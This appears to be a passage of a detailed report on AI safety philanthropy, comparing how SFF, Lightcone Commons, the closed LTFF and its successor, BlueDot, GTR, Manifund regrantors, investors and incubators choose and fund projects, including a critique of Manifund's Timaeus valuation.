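SFC disputed other points, saying that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 applications and did divide the detailed work among themselves. The bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three applications, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. SFC also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete for attention with the careful ones.

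Even after the correction about the 50 applications, the time estimate is too low. Thirty hours would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50, with no time to skim the other 150 or discuss any of them. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported much the same experience. Mowshowitz had served as an SFF evaluator four times and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". Mowshowitz wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, but still viewed SFF positively overall, and the AI tools had improved.

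The critic also thought SFF did more good than harm, and guessed that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. Part of the loss occurs because the evaluators change and nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would. This is a handicap when SFF considers a renewal, but it matters less for a first grant because a new organization has little history.

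### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, had worked with SFC on the S-Process software. In July 2026, he launched a separate platform, open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a process that keeps the core of the S-Process but drops many of SFF's requirements.

Evaluators on the platform submit a "funding order", which sets out how they would distribute money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar there was only as good as a dollar to Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either was only as good as a dollar to Gamma, and so on. Funders write a similar order for evaluators and can add projects of their own choice. A funding order contains all the information that mattered in Ruth's and Omar's curves, since only the comparisons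 counted. It may also be harder to get wrong, because an evaluator can read it as a list of who gets the next dollar.

When several funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $9 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000. A second is giving $3 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $75,000.

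The rule addresses a familiar problem among donors, who would each prefer to wait for others to pay for the projects they all like and keep their own money for projects only they care about. It doesn't remove the temptation entirely. If the larger funder in the example pretended to have no interest, the smaller one would pay the whole $150,000, and the larger one would save $75,000 while the project still received its full funding. Habryka calls the rule imperfect but good enough. Mowshowitz adds that participants can't game the system without making it obvious, which is some protection in a small group whose members expect to work together again.

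Each funder gives its own money, and nobody on the platform can veto a grant, even one that all the other funders consider a mistake. Until the round ends, a funder can change its mind or leave. Once it has locked in its choices, it has two months to send the money, and Habryka will bar it from later rounds if it doesn't.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges another 3%, both on top of the grants. An evaluator whom funders trust with $2 million would earn $40,000. Because the pay depends on how much money funders route through an evaluator, it rewards careful work that funders can see, but it could also tempt an evaluator to recommend what the wealthiest funders already like.

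The July announcement gave an estimate of at least 40 to 50 hours for a new evaluator to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each later round. But evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and Mowshowitz planned to ignore most projects outside a few familiar areas. The application has four required sections, and a project can enter the round without a Speculation Grant. Individuals can also apply, and Lightcone will provide fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable.

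This freedom has a drawback for unproven founders. SFF's skimming rule ensures that every evaluator in the round sees each eligible application, but on Lightcone Commons, a project in an unfashionable area could be read only by the staff who screen applications. Evaluators also see the screeners' rating of one to five stars with each application, so a founder with a poor rating may struggle to get an independent assessment.

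Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. By November, Lightcone Commons had settled the round's grants, and Manifund put the round at $45 million in its list of funders that month. Lightcone's first estimate, like SFF's recent ones, was far too low. The two largest named donors also fund SFF, so the new platform gives founders more a second chance to be evaluated than access to new money, although at least two anonymous donors also joined.

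### Insiders and good salesmen

Funders want evaluators who know AI safety well, but most of those people work for organizations that need grants. For example, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a Main Track evaluator in SFF's 2025 round, in which MIRI received $1.6 million. The breakdown is reassuring in that case, because about 97% of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, of which Soares was not a member, and only $46,000 came from the Main Track.

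Outsiders can't always make such a check, because three of the twelve evaluators that year chose to remain anonymous. Other ties are between grantees and SFF itself. The largest grant in SFF's 2026 round, $3.68 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped build the S-Process software. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose volunteer president, Andrew Critch, established SFF, received $549,000. The evaluators and donors may simply have admired the work, so neither grant is evidence of favoritism, but a founder without such ties could reasonably wonder whether they helped.

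SFF's main safeguard is to change its evaluators regularly, while Lightcone Commons relies on openness. Funders can read most of the evaluations, watch evaluators debate, and bring in evaluators of their own. Habryka places no restrictions on which organizations an evaluator may recommend, so evaluators can apparently recommend their own employers. The first group of evaluators included Soares, Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, one of the round's funders. Openness is a safeguard only if funders take the time to examine the evaluations and debates. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators should spend about ten hours reading and watching, but a busy donor may well spend less.

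Persuasive applicants are a problem for any funder, and Habryka acknowledges that applicants have an incentive to "pitch themselves aggressively". A method that lets one enthusiastic evaluator get a project funded makes this worse. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular bad project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 46%. A committee that required a majority would almost never make that mistake, but it would also reject many of the unusual projects that turn out well.

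The method limits the damage in two ways. A mistaken evaluator can spend only the share of money funders have entrusted to them, and colleagues who see through the pitch can argue against it before the round closes. Mowshowitz credits SFF with persuading participants not to game the process and excluding those who try.

Evaluators for Lightcone Commons can recommend organizations that never applied, which helps founders who do good work but write poor proposals. From the second round on, they will also be able to see any comments that earlier evaluators chose to share about a returning applicant. For first-time applicants, who have no such record, evaluators must either rely on what the founders have written or spend some of their limited hours talking to people who know the founders.

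## Small funds open to anyone

Some founders need only $30,000 to try out an idea. Few large foundations want to make a grant that small, and the next funding round may be months away. Small open funds let anyone apply at any time, without an introduction. For years the main one in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It closed in August 2026, and several newer funds now take the kinds of applications it received.

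### Why large foundations leave small grants to others

A grantmaker has to do much the same work for a grant of any size: read the plan, call references, think about what could go wrong and check that the payment is legal. A commenter on *some things i noticed while larping as a grantmaker* thought funding one $1 million project was obviously easier than funding five $200,000 ones. Hazell estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers. For 60 people to give away the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026, each would have to give about $31 million. In grants of $50,000, that is more than 600 a year per person, or two to three every working day.

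A small fund can save time by checking applications less thoroughly. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF in 2021, approved $1,571 for someone to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. A colleague had a good impression of the applicant, and because the sum was small, Bergal accepted the applicant's view that the course would be useful.

This gets harder to justify as a grant approaches the cost of a first hire. Also in 2021, another LTFF manager, Adam Gleave, investigated an application from David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. Gleave reviewed a list of prospective PhD students and asked a current student whether the department really was short of computing power. The grant was for up to $200,000, and the LTFF hoped to recover as much as $120,000 of that from SFF, according to the fund's May 2021 report. A large foundation could have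 spent the same effort on a grant many times that size.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career development and transition program to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it, according to Manifund. This lets Coefficient Giving pay for small grants without evaluating them itself.

Software may also bring the cost down. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an experiment with AI in the first round of review, where generalists cut more than 70 proposals a year to about 15. But someone still has to decide whether to trust the applicants on the shortlist.

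### What the LTFF funded

The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. It took applications in rounds until 2021, when it began accepting them all year.

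Most of the LTFF's managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the field, because the fund wanted people who did the kind of work it funded to make the decisions. As a result, managers often knew the applicants. Evan Hubinger, for example, stayed out of the vote on a $60,000 grant to a researcher he was mentoring.

Most of the LTFF's grants were not seed funding. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a report on 18 grants worth $982,469, mainly describes payments for one person's research, studies or salary. A few grants helped start organizations, and the clearest case is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI had been a research center at the University of Oxford until its head, Allan Dafoe, took a senior role at DeepMind and could no longer lead it there. Its leaders decided to set up an independent nonprofit and asked for $257,000 to cover legal costs, salaries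 for the first two hires, and three months' pay for the person setting it up. The LTFF paid $177,000 and another funder paid the remaining $80,000.

GovAI was new only as a legal entity. Bergal could judge it on its years of research and the people it had trained, and she worried mainly that it would lose some of the prestige that comes with a university. Krueger also had a strong record before he started the Cambridge lab.

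The LTFF took more of a chance on the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), a summer research program for students. It gave $34,064 in early 2021 for what appears to be the same program, and then $11,094 to pay four extra students. Bergal wrote that CHERI was too new for her to be sure of its quality, but she thought that accepting students and then not paying them would be unhealthy for the group. The LTFF's reports don't rule out earlier funders for Krueger's lab or CHERI, so these early grants may not have been the first.

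Open funds also have to consider why an applicant hasn't found money elsewhere. Gleave was often reluctant to fund PhD students because good candidates can usually get other funding, which leaves the LTFF with a disproportionate number whom other funders have rejected. Gleave made an exception for one student, who received $250,000, because the rules of most other funding sources excluded that student. A manager can ask the same question about a founder. Rejections from several funders are a warning, but a founder with no contacts may never have had the chance to pitch to one.

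### Why it closed

According to Manifund, the LTFF gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year. Its public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, totaling $1.2 million. The real fall may have been smaller, since the database is incomplete. For 2026 it lists $0.69 million, while EA Funds' chart shows $1.52 million. A shortage of money can't fully explain the fall, and a shortage of managers' time was probably the bigger constraint. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it announced its closure, three times what it had recorded giving in 2025.

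Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). One reason was that several other funders were by then making many AI safety grants, including for career changes, policy work and technical research. The managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable to them, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

Parikh did not want to solve the problem by becoming a full-time grantmaker. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing research, so they rarely know an area well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook. They also find it hard to change direction, partly because of past commitments. In Parikh's view, the field most lacks people who notice neglected considerations and act on them, and spending more hours on evaluation won't fix that.

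Legal constraints were another frustration. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. Such grants must be checked more carefully to make sure they serve a charitable purpose. They took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and exposed it to legal and reputational risk, so Parikh began to avoid some possible grants. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) mentions an earlier case, in which the LTFF passed a grant to a private funder because part of the work might have fallen outside what a charity could support.

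The LTFF set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and about $0.9 million to start a successor at EA Funds. Lightcone waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because Habryka had managed grants for the LTFF and now ran the platform. A commenter replied that the fee was less of a concern than the likelihood that, in a field this small, the people allocating the money would give some of it to friends and former colleagues.

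### The bet on full-time staff

EA Funds calls the LTFF's successor the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh wanted a new name because the LTFF's record reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose charities, has not evaluated the new fund, according to its *Transformative AI Fund* page.

Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. EA Funds planned to hire an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. EA Funds is copying its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent growth it credits mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired a strong team.

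Parikh and EA Funds are trying to fix different problems, so they disagree less than it first appears. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help greatly in getting through small applications at CEA. The LTFF's part-time managers struggled with routine work such as reporting. Their July 2021 report came out late, and their last detailed account covers grants only up to March 2024. A full-time team should be able to answer applicants and publish reports on schedule, but working full-time wouldn't make it any better at recognizing an unusual idea, which was Parikh's main concern. The new fund has tried to keep some of the old expertise by making Parikh an adviser.

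By November 1, 2026, the fund had not published any grants or its first quarterly report, which it had promised to publish by the end of the year. This may be partly due to timing, since the public database listed no third-quarter grants from any of EA Funds' funds.

### Where a founder can apply now

The table compares the Transformative AI Fund with BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants and the GTR AI Safety Fund, all of which accept applications year-round.

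| Fund | Who can get money | What it supports | Grants made public by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organizations, and older ones with a new project | Technical safety and governance, plus fieldbuilding and forecasting | None |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | New projects and organizations, including some for-profits | AI safety and biosecurity | 19 grants worth $1.5M, with no list |
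| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage organizations | Loss of control, cybersecurity, mass-casualty weapons, concentration of power, international agreements, and AI's gradual effects on people | Some recipients since 2023, without amounts |

The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It takes open applications instead of working from a list of projects it wants, because it expects many of its best grants to be ones it wouldn't have thought to ask for. This is the opposite of the active grantmaking that Kim describes, and it leaves a gap unfilled if no applicant wants to work on it.

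The new fund can still support the kinds of individuals, companies and policy-adjacent projects that the LTFF found difficult to fund. CEA is trying to make these grants easier, but it is still the charity responsible for them. These applicants may have an easier time with Lightcone Commons, which can also fund 501(c)(4) groups, US nonprofits that can lobby more freely than charities.

BlueDot Impact began making grants through its courses. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 small grants, mostly to people who had taken or helped teach a course and needed a few hundred dollars for computing. BlueDot has since made 1,359 Rapid Grants, averaging about $3,200, while its Seed Grants average about $79,000. A founder could use a Rapid Grant to test an idea and then apply for a Seed Grant to start an organization. Applicants no longer need any connection with the courses, but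 BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China, which excludes many possible founders.

The German technology investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up the Global Technology Risk Foundation (GTR) in Berlin in 2023. It launched its open fund in September 2026, when Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Spread evenly, that is about €7–17 million a year, more than the LTFF gave in any recent year. GTR says it chooses people rather than predefined projects, and asks applicants for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. Its earlier recipients include Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

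The arrival of these funders supports Parikh's view that the LTFF was no longer so badly needed, though more clearly for individuals than for new organizations. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in Career Transition Grants, more than three times as much as in Seed Grants. GTR could reduce this imbalance, but it hasn't published how it plans to divide its money.

### What one open round received

In 2026, the founders of the grantmaking.ai database ran a grant round with $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi. They offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, and individuals could apply without a legal entity. They received 581 applications and funded 33, or just under 6%, with an average grant of about $30,000.

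Of the 581 applications, the organizers screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed only 91. If all 33 winners were among those 91, the round left 58 endorsed projects without a grant. Funding them at the same average grant size would have taken about $1.8 million more. By that measure, the round needed nearly three times its budget, a far smaller shortage than the number of applications suggests.

The round is also better evidence of demand for small research grants than for seed funding, because some of the projects it funded might grow into organizations but don't have to. Manifund's list of awards on the round's account includes $19,650 for a public monitor of China's AI registry and $15,000 to formalize mathematical safety research in a language that computers can check.

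Success rates are also low outside AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a general-purpose round run by Scott Alexander's blog funded 42 of 654 applications, about 6%. Alexander turned down some good ideas for lack of money and others because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. The grantmaking.ai team had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if its first round went well, but by November it had not announced a second round.

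## Regranting by individuals

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who usually has a job in the field and decides which projects to fund. The work takes a few hours a month, which suits people who could judge small proposals well but often don't want to become full-time grantmakers. A regrantor doesn't need a committee's agreement, whereas the LTFF's managers voted on applications. Unlike angel investors, who put their own money into new companies in the hope of a profit, regrantors who choose badly lose the donor's money and perhaps the chance of another budget.

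### From the Future Fund to Manifund

The FTX Future Fund pioneered the model in 2022. It began with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022). By April it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Regrantors found and vouched for projects. Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

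In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) called regranting the funding model it was most excited about. It planned a more systematic review once the trial ended in October, but FTX collapsed in November.

Austin Chen and colleagues started Manifund's regranting program in 2023, with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund didn't pay its regrantors, and it published every grant along with the regrantor's name and reasons.

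A founder first posts a public proposal that covers the plan, the team's record, the project's possible harms and any other funding. Regrantors can also approach someone who hasn't applied, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did with the research group Forethought. A regrantor who likes the project commits an amount and explains why on the project's page. Other regrantors and ordinary donors can add money there, and anyone can comment. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and fits the organization's charitable mission, get a signed agreement and send the money. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, so the founder doesn't have to find one. It asks donors to contribute 5% toward its costs.

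Manifund distributed $6 million through 144 grants in 2025, and $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, with about two full-time staff. Regrantors gave roughly a third of the 2025 money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 regrants worth $2.0 million for the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026. About half were for $5,000 or less, and many of those paid for expenses such as conference travel, so only some of the money was seed funding. By contrast, one regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney.

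Manifund is seeking $2 million to $5 million from donors for its next program. It is also inviting people who have at least $50,000 of their own to give to join as "self-funded" regrantors. They would get Manifund's paperwork and access to its network but would risk their own money, as angel investors do.

### Two funds with one decision-maker

The Falcon Fund applies the same method to a whole fund. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, launched it in April 2026 and takes no salary. It offers $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week. Manifund's *Falcon Fund* describes it as an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in what advanced AI will mean for animals, so most AI safety founders would be poor candidates, even though Manifund includes it in its bulletin of AI safety funders. One early grant paid $20,000 for training data meant to help AI models reason well about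 animal welfare. Abramovitch wrote on the fund's public page that the data was unlikely to affect models much at that scale. By late September, the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is far larger. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly, and it has about one full-time employee. It pools money from several donors and has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. It takes no open applications, so a founder's best chance may be to post a proposal on Manifund, where the fund has supported 46 projects.

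Zhang also makes investments and loans. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* mentions a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp and a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds or repayments to the regrantor's account, where they can fund new projects.

### The case for part-time grantmakers

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argued that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". People inside the field hear about good projects early. They can fund a project on a hunch without persuading colleagues, and with a small budget they need to find only a few excellent projects. A professional with tens of millions to grant has presumably funded the best projects already and is now choosing among weaker ones.

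There is decent evidence that insiders hear about projects early. Future Fund staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects their regrantors found. At Manifund, Becker came across Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who might never have applied to a foundation, since he was unsure whether even to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. In October 2023, Becker paid Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million.

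Regrantors don't always spend their budgets on such discoveries. Manifund (2025) advised them to look for small grants within their own networks, since an organization that has raised $1 million should already be known to larger funders. Yet $500,000, a quarter of that cycle's money, went to Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure, SFF's largest grantee in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave Lightcone $25,000, acknowledged that the budget wasn't meant for this kind of work. Looking for unknown projects takes time, and regrantors have other jobs. By mid-June 2022, about ten weeks after the Future Fund expanded its program, more than half of its regrantors had made no grants.

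Regrantors' early knowledge may matter more than their freedom to follow a hunch. The Future Fund said that about 80% of the money its regrantors gave went to grants it would probably have been happy to make without deferring to them. But that figure mostly reflects a few large grants. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up about $23 million of the $31 million total, while the 110 grants below $50,000 came to $2 million. The figure could be 80% even if every one of those small grants was a hunch that the staff didn't share.

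Gavin Leech made one of Manifund's boldest grants, $97,000 for a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. He admired the filmmakers' earlier work and could vouch for their claim that using AI made the film far cheaper than traditional production. A committee of safety researchers would probably have struggled to agree on funding it. It is too early to tell whether the grant was a good one.

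Nobody has measured whether the first $100,000 given by a part-time regrantor does as much good as the last $100,000 given by a professional grantmaker. The closest evidence is the Future Fund's early impression that regrants were about as good as its other grants, but that compares whole programs rather than the last dollars a professional gives. Hazell saw plausible proposals fail because nobody could evaluate them, which suggests that professionals may run out of time before they run out of good projects. If so, a professional's last $100,000 could do nearly as much good as the first, and regrantors would be useful mainly because they add hours for evaluating projects. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the Future Fund's open call, though that comparison leaves out the regrantors' own time.

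In a conversation with Chen, Oliver Habryka went further and rejected grantmaking as a specialized profession, for much the same reason that Parikh gave when closing the LTFF. Manifund, however, welcomes professional grantmakers whose employers can't make certain grants. Its 2025 regrantors included Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considers grants below $200,000. A separate budget let O'Gara fund smaller projects and ones that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Part of regranting's advantage must therefore come from small budgets with few rules, regardless of who holds them.

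### The Timaeus valuation

Manifund's main evidence that its regrantors choose well is a list of past successes.

| Recipient | Regrants | First outside money for an organization or project? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in 2023 | Yes | Merged into Resolution |
| Rob Long | $7,200 in 2023 | No, career grant | Founded Eleos AI |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | Yes | Built research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
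| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 in 2023 | No, career grant | Leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP | $190,000 in 2024 | No, research project grant | Became a standard test of AI models' hazardous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 in 2023–24 | Yes | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | No, other funders came first | Grew to about 40 people |

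Timaeus began as a six-month project to test developmental interpretability, an approach that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had mentored its leader, Jesse Hoogland, and funded the project in August 2023. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money partly because Hubinger had endorsed it, so the regrantors did not judge the project independently of one another. The regrantors paid first, but other funders could also have spotted the project, since the team's Manifund proposal mentioned that it had already sent similar, broader requests to SFF and another grant program, Lightspeed.

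Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) valued the grant as if it had been an investment in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from SFF. After the 2026 merger, Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million. That is 53 times the 2023 total, so the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then ($5.2 million).

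The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself in each year's funding round, but it leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the 2023 investors would have held about half their original share after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. Their money would have grown 27-fold instead of 53-fold, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget.

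These figures also depend on using the full $160 million, of which Coefficient committed only $108 million outright. Crediting Timaeus with a fifth of the $108 million would make the stake worth about $5.2 million even without dilution, so the grant would roughly match the budget. But Manifund believed that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and crediting Timaeus with half of the money would raise all these figures.

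None of them measures impact. Coefficient's grant shows that its staff have high hopes for Resolution, whose research is still unproven. Fundraising totals also rise when funders have more to give. Coefficient's own commitments were on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. As a result, many groups that survived those years could have raised much more without doing better work.

Unlike an investor's return, a donor's impact depends on whether someone else would have provided the money. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without the regrants, in which case their main benefit was letting the team start several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland confirmed the earlier start and was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had helped persuade SFF. Those are real benefits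 for $143,000, but much smaller than creating a fifth of Resolution.

Manifund also chose its successes in hindsight, by asking an AI model to rank its past regrants and using six of the top eight. A funder that backs long shots expects most of them to fail, so a few large successes could justify the program. Judging whether they do would require looking at all 331 regrants shown on Manifund's public dashboard by mid-2026, and preferably comparing them with another funder's small grants from the same years.

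### Friends, colleagues and employers

Hubinger could judge Hoogland's promise because they had worked together. Regranting depends on such private knowledge, so a rule against funding acquaintances would remove much of its value. Manifund relies on disclosure instead, and its form for regrantors asks about romantic, professional, financial, family and housemate relationships with the recipient. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave Lightcone $50,000 and noted publicly that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

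When Manifund launched the program, a commenter objected that it had given a $50,000 budget to Weinberg, who had little grantmaking experience and was in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they were now married, that Weinberg worked on the website, and that both of them needed budgets to test it properly. Chen also invited readers to judge Weinberg's first two grants. The commenter then found the arrangement more palatable, though still a little odd. Weinberg kept the budget and went on to help fund Timaeus.

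Conflicts of interest from working at AI companies are harder to address through disclosure. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, while Hubinger, Becker and another regrantor, Ethan Perez, work at Anthropic. They understand the companies' models and research far better than most outsiders. They may also, even without meaning to, favor safety work their employers would welcome over work that would restrict those employers. Such a bias would show mainly in the projects they passed over, but Manifund's public explanations cover only the ones they chose. Manifund tries to include people from competing companies, but that wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

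The Astralis Foundation avoids part of this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Manifund, by contrast, hopes that regrantors at AI companies will now pay for part of their own budgets. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* also lists investors, policy specialists and a protest organizer, who would broaden the range of views if they joined.

Openness also has drawbacks. Manifund has had to ask people not to use regrantors' profile pages to request donations, whereas the Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private. At its launch, Manifund advised founders with sensitive projects to apply to other funders, because it would publish everything. The much larger AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund discloses far less. Manifund's database includes an estimate that the fund has given a total of $47 million, but links only 9% of that to specific grants.

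## Investors, accelerators and incubators

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund invested $400,000 in Equistamp. Unlike a grant, an investment requires a founder to give up a share of the company.

### What an investor buys

After a funder has paid a grant, it can influence the recipient mainly through the grant agreement and the prospect of a renewal. An investor owns part of the company, and so has a claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange, and usually has some say in later decisions. Investors who lead a large round often ask for a board seat and a veto over matters such as a sale. Charities have no shares to sell, so only founders who set up a company can raise money this way.

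Very young companies often raise money with a SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round, so the two sides can put off valuing a company that has no sales. They agree only on a valuation cap, the highest valuation at which the investor's money will convert into shares.

Suppose an investor pays $500,000 on a SAFE with a post-money cap of $10 million. "Post-money" means that the $10 million includes the money raised through SAFEs. If investors in the next round value the company above the cap, the SAFE investor gets $500,000 ÷ $10 million, or 5% of the company, measured just before the new money comes in. At a valuation of $40 million, that 5% is worth $2 million. If the new investors value the company at only $8 million, the SAFE converts at that valuation instead of the cap, and the SAFE investor gets 6.25%.

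Selling shares to new investors dilutes existing stakes. If the new investors buy 20% of the company, a 5% stake falls to 4%. A standard SAFE has no interest or repayment date, and it gives the investor no vote until it converts. If the company fails before then, the investor can claim only what remains after its debts are paid, which is often nothing.

Many startups fail, so an investor's gains on the successes have to cover the losses on the failures. An investor who puts $500,000 into each of ten startups on these terms and loses everything on nine needs the tenth stake to be worth $5 million to break even. For a 4% stake to be worth that much, the company must be worth $125 million. A 15-person group that tests AI models for a few steady customers could do a lot for safety without approaching that value. A venture investor would probably turn it down or press it to become something bigger.

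Foundations can accept lower returns. US tax rules let them make program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases made mainly for a charitable purpose, provided that profit isn't a significant purpose. *A grant isn’t always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) recommends these investments because foundations can reuse the money that comes back, but only a small fraction of foundations make them. An essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review says that philanthropists in such deals find investors who seek a return greedy, while investors find the concessions foolish. It also says that funders who are generous with grants become "risk-averse nitpickers" when the recipient is a company.

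An investment can also do no good if someone else would have made it. To make a difference, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Impact investing*, it must leave the company with more capital than it would otherwise have had. This usually means accepting a lower return or investing where others can't or won't. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. A safety-minded investor who joined that round would mostly have displaced other investors' money. The $400,000 for Equistamp may have made more difference, if no commercial investor was offering similar terms.

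### Who invests, and on what terms

Angel investors invest their own money, often tens of thousands of dollars at a time. Like regrantors, they can decide alone and quickly. An angel who works in AI may also know the company's first customers. But a founder raising $500,000 from angels may have to persuade ten or more people, one by one.

Venture funds write larger checks, mostly with money from outside investors. A few specialize in AI safety, including the Safe AI Fund, run by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Halcyon Futures has both a venture fund and a nonprofit, so it suits founders who haven't yet chosen a legal form. According to Manifund, Halcyon makes seed grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits and investments of "up to $5M, and sometimes much more". Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 new organizations and companies, but founders can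 approach it only by email. Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit, also invests in companies in its areas of interest.

Founders can reach some of these investors through a grant application. In its guidance for Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving offers to forward the best for-profit proposals it can't fund to investors who care about safety, if the founder agrees.

An accelerator takes a group of young companies through a program of fixed length and usually receives a small stake in each. Seldon Lab runs one for companies working on the risks of advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure ran another, called Surplus, for software startups. It offered founders $100,000 on a SAFE with a $2 million post-money cap. That converts to 5%, the same share as in the earlier example for a fifth of the money. A founder who already had an investor willing to accept a $10 million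 cap could have raised $100,000 for 1%, and so in effect gave up the other 4% for workspace, weekly office hours with Austin Chen and Oliver Habryka, and a chance to present to investors and philanthropic funders at the end. A founder with no other offer would have had no company without giving up the 5%.

Incubators start earlier, sometimes before founders have a cofounder or a legal form. Catalyze Impact's pilot program, held in London in the winter of 2024–25, produced eleven organizations. At least three were companies, and three others were nonprofits, or expected to be, but were open to becoming businesses. Anchor Research, which studies how AI agents behave over days or weeks, could use as little as $50,000 in funding, while TamperSec, which makes a box that protects AI hardware from physical attack, could use $2 million. Catalyze introduced the founders to a network of seed funders,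 and some received their first funding that way.

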